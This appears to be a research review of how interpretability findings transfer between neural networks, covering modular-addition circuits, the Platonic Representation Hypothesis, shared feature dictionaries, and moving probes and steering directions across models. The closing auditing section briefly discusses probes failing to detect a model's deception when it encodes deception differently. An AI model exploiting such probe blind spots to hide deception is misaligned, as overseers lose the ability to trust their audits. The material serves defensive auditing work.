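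The frequencies themselves are not predictable, because modular addition has a symmetry. Multiplying every number by 8 preserves sums, since $8a + 8b = 8(a+b)$. Feeding the first network $8a$ and $8b$ and then dividing its answer by 8 (possible because 113 is prime) therefore gives another network that adds correctly. Its frequencies are eight times the old ones, and they reduce to 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54 after removing full turns and reversals. If training starts from random embeddings and random training pairs, it is equally likely to produce either network. The same goes for multiplying by any other number from 1 to 112, so each of the 56 frequencies is equally likely to appear. Two networks with five frequencies each should share about 0.45 of a frequency on average.

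An investigator who deleted frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 from the second network would therefore probably remove little that the network uses, and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't add by rotation. The likely errors also differ between the networks. If the frequencies have equal weight, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 too high or too low in the first network and 2 too high or too low in the second.

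| Finding about the first network | What to do for the second |
|---|---|
| Numbers lie on a few circles | Assume it, then check with a Fourier transform |
| Scores are sums of cosines of $a+b-c$ | Assume it, then check by ablation |
| Five frequencies | Expect a similar number |
| Frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Measure again |
| Which hidden units serve each frequency | Measure again |
| Closest wrong answers are 16 away | Recalculate from the new frequencies |

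These assumptions are safe only if the models' designs match. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding would use nearly all 56 frequencies, and the scores of a Pizza network would also depend on $a-b$.

Researchers can transfer mainly a procedure from one model to another, in which they take the Fourier transform, pick out the peaks and ablate them. The procedure is short because researchers know every possible irrep in advance from group theory. McCracken and colleagues use relabelling to convert units of any frequency to frequency 1, which lets them compare units from different networks directly. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that researchers may eventually be able to predict a network's features from its initial weights.

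### The shared-code hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the much broader proposal that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

Their main test used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model's code, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions in a language model's code. The score is the average share of neighbours in common,

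$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|V_i\cap L_i|}{10},$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $V_i$ is the set of ten neighbours of item $i$ in the vision model's code, and $L_i$ is the corresponding set in the language model's code. They reported the best score over all pairs of layers, and better language models scored higher.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the codes are unrelated. Wider codes have more dimensions that can correlate by chance. If two independent codes have $d_x$ and $d_y$ uncorrelated dimensions of unit variance, the squared sample covariances between them, measured over $n$ inputs, add up to $d_xd_y/(n-1)$ on average rather than zero. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score among them tends to be higher by chance.

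To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image, repeated the whole search over layers, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not about how far apart they are.

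In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they used persistent homology to build a global measure that ignores distances. The method grows a ball around each item, and as the balls grow, separate pieces merge, with each merger linking two particular items. For $n$ items, the resulting $n-1$ links form the shortest network that connects them all, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. This score also rose with capability after correction. When they also required the lengths of shared links to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. The same happened when they required distances to shared neighbours to match. Models therefore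 share relations beyond small neighbourhoods, but agree much less on distances.

Neighbour scores also depend on how many items researchers compare. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the ten-neighbour score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data continued to agree as the collection grew. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. The score stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection, so the models share broad categories but not fine detail.

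Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with capability levelled off for newer language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 with the detailed captions cut to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement with the vision model. Even with good captions, vision and language models reached a neighbour score of only about 0.3, against about 0.5 for models of the same kind. These experiments used 1,024 items, so they don't resolve the objection about fine detail.

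Noisy captions can hide agreement, just as measurement error weakens correlations. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that correcting for the noise changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of scale. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that some of the disagreement is real, because images and text contain different information. It argues against full convergence but says that partial alignment probably exists.

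None of these scores shows whether two models compute in the same way. On a modulo-113 circle, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 112 at frequency 1, but 8 and 105 at frequency 14, so two networks could follow the same algorithm and share none of these neighbours. Conversely, language models that all place the months on a circle may add months differently.

### Matching neurons and features

An interpretation often concerns a particular neuron, which usually has no counterpart in other models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) examines when such neurons emerge in training, whether they persist and how they affect the model.

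Larger structures recur more reliably. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the attention heads of four language models, trained in the same way from different seeds, respond to different kinds of token. The overall layout was very similar in all four, but the details differed. The paper examines only one of the models closely and does not identify what caused the differences.

Researchers can also compare models by training a sparse autoencoder dictionary for each one and pairing the features whose activity correlates best, but this matches only a minority of features. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, point out that separately trained dictionaries disagree on most features even when only the seed differs. An unmatched feature is therefore weak evidence that two models differ.

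The alternative is to train one dictionary for several models, as a crosscoder does. Ognev and colleagues built a version for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder for the shared dictionary. During training, the features are sometimes selected using all four models and sometimes using only one, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

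When only one model was running, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3 per cent of the variance in activity, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate dictionaries. An ordinary crosscoder explained 57.4 per cent, partly because it reconstructed Gemma poorly. The activity of shared features was 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as that of features paired after training.

These results show that a common dictionary can describe all four models. But one loss term in its training requires each model's features to reconstruct the other models' activity, so high correlations don't show that the features would have matched without that term. The labels are more independent evidence, because the training never rewarded shared meaning. One label per shared feature described the models' activity about as well as labels written for separate dictionaries, though this comparison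 included only features with clear labels.

A shared dictionary can also accommodate new models. Ognev and colleagues froze theirs and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model, which kept the existing labels. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports similar success with a common space for Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. A single dictionary in that space preserved the models' ability to predict text 93.8 to 98.8 per cent as well as dictionaries trained separately for each model. It also reconstructed the activity of OLMo, which was not used to train it.

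### Moving probes and steering directions

A probe scores a model's activity along one direction to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true. Steering adds a direction to the activity to change what the model does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested how well probes and steering directions transfer between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

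They first checked whether the same direction within a model can both detect a concept and control it, and found that a direction that detects a concept well can control it poorly. The best probes take account of how widely examples of each class are spread. For truthfulness, the directions from these probes changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the plain difference between the average true and false examples did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

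Directions can't simply be copied between models whose activity has different dimensions and scales. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be two models' activity on the same text. Sadeghi and Becker used texts unrelated to the concepts to fit a matrix $M_{A\to B}$, plus a constant offset, that predicts $h_B$ from $h_A$. They fitted $M_{B\to A}$ separately for the reverse direction. A steering direction $\delta$ is a change in activity, so it goes forward through the first matrix and the offset cancels. A probe $w$ has to score activity in the new model, which means estimating the old model's activity first:

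$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^{\mathsf T}\,w_A.$$

The transferred probe kept more of its performance than the transferred steering direction did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, or in 9 of 12 after adjusting for the best probes being close to perfect. However, 9 of the 12 results were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The matrices also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss in performance may come from the matrices rather than from differences between the models.

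Average transfer results can hide failures in individual cases. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that change the language of a reply from a smaller Gemma 2 model and applied them to a larger one. They worked nearly as well as the larger model's own directions for some languages and hardly at all for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using the same kind of transfer to steer large models with vectors found in small ones.

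In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared the directions that affect a model's output. For each word, they calculated the direction in an intermediate layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that point or later. They then fitted a rotation between two models' directions on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. In late layers, steering a model with a direction rotated from the other model changed the scores of other words in much the same pattern as steering with its own direction (correlation 0.72). The best linear map gave a correlation of 0.78, and a rotation fitted to shuffled words gave zero.

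A rotation preserves angles, so this is fairly strong evidence that language models share geometry. But much of that shared geometry may come from the last step of the computation. A map fitted only to the models' output weights, ignoring the layers in between, reached 0.68. Those layers added much more in the early parts of the models.

Murphy and Brostow also moved directions between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. A transferred direction for an object raised the odds of the right class about twentyfold relative to the other classes. In log-odds, this was less than a quarter of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of the rise was shared with closely related classes.

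| What researchers moved | Share of the receiving model's own performance |
|---|---|
| Probes for truthfulness or sentiment, between language models (Sadeghi and Becker) | 81–91% of accuracy above chance |
| Steering directions for the same concepts | 44–93% of the effect |
| Probes for questions a model can't answer | 89–96% of accuracy above chance |
| Steering directions towards "I don't know" | 30–79% of the effect |
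| Word directions, from language models to image classifiers (Murphy and Brostow) | 23% of the effect |
| Class directions, from image classifiers to language models | 20% of the effect |

"Accuracy" here means how often a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

### Methods that cross between neuroscience and interpretability

Researchers who compare networks have taken several methods from neuroscience. Murphy and Brostow write that the practice of comparing systems by their tables of similarities between stimuli comes from representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed for brain data. Network researchers have also followed neuroscientists in using persistent homology. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied networks that add numbers, and sorted the hidden units by frequency before looking for discs and tori, much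 as Gardner and colleagues sorted grid cells into modules.

Artificial networks are useful for finding out what comparisons of topology can miss, because researchers can inspect the weights. Clock and Pizza networks have the same disc of activity at the first hidden layer but different final scores. A neuroscientist who found the same topology in two brain regions would have no comparable way to discover such a difference from the recordings alone.

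Cell typing has proved useful in path integrators. Chu and colleagues classified units by their firing maps, as experimenters classify neurons, and then traced the flow of information. The choice of classes matters, because if they had looked only for hexagonal units, they would have missed the band units that do much of the integrating.

Predictions from networks have had less success in animals so far. Recorded place cells lack the symmetry that Sorscher and colleagues' theory requires. The small rotation between neighbouring modules that Dorrell and colleagues predicted has had more success, though only in a rough comparison. No decisive intervention has yet tested the most consequential prediction, that band cells integrate movement in brains.

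### How far transfer should extend

The best argument for broad transfer is that models share tasks and data. If the data have a symmetry, there is reason to expect models that learn their statistics to develop the same irreps, whatever their design. The number codes of language models partly support this. *Convergent Evolution* reports that linear classifiers can read a number's remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, if the data, architecture and training method are suitable. An investigator who finds these remainders in a small transformer therefore has good reason to look for them in a much larger one.

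But most features of language models have no known group. Nobody has identified reversible transformations that turn one degree of truthfulness into another the way adding an hour moves the hand of a clock. Transfer doesn't require a group, since Sadeghi and Becker's probes for truthfulness and sentiment transferred fairly well. Without a group, however, there is no theory of which concepts will transfer, and no complete list of alternatives to search when a concept doesn't. With a modulo-113 network, an investigator who doesn't find the five expected frequencies can try the other 51.

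The other main objection is that models with similar codes can use different mechanisms. The LSTM in *Convergent Evolution* had the usual Fourier peaks but no readable remainders. Murphy and Brostow partly answer this objection by comparing the effects of interventions as well as patterns of activity. But two models can respond alike to an intervention in one layer and still reach their answers by different steps. Murphy and Brostow's measure is also an average over many contexts and describes only small changes, so it can miss a mechanism that a model uses in unusual situations.

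### Auditing a new model

An auditor should treat findings from an old model as hypotheses about the new one. The modest losses reported for probes can matter a lot when the concept is rare. Suppose a model's own probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 97 per cent of the time. A transferred probe that keeps 81 to 91 per cent of the accuracy above chance would rank them correctly 88 to 93 per cent of the time. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of negative cases, the original probe detects about 63 per cent of positive cases, while the transferred probe detects only about 26 to 40 per cent.

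The auditor therefore needs labelled examples from the new model to measure this loss and set a new threshold. Old labels may not be valid for the new model if they depend on the model. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the three models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65). The auditor also needs to test steering separately, comparing it with steering along the new model's own direction and along a random direction that disturbs unrelated text equally.

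A negative result is the hardest to interpret. If a transferred probe detects no deception, the model may not be deceptive, the map between the models may have failed, or the new model may encode deception in another direction. Testing the probe on known cases in the new model can expose the last two problems, but only for the kinds of deception the auditor thought to include. Similarly, a frozen dictionary may have no entry for a feature that none of the original models had. Training a new dictionary on the activity that the old one fails to reconstruct could help find such features.
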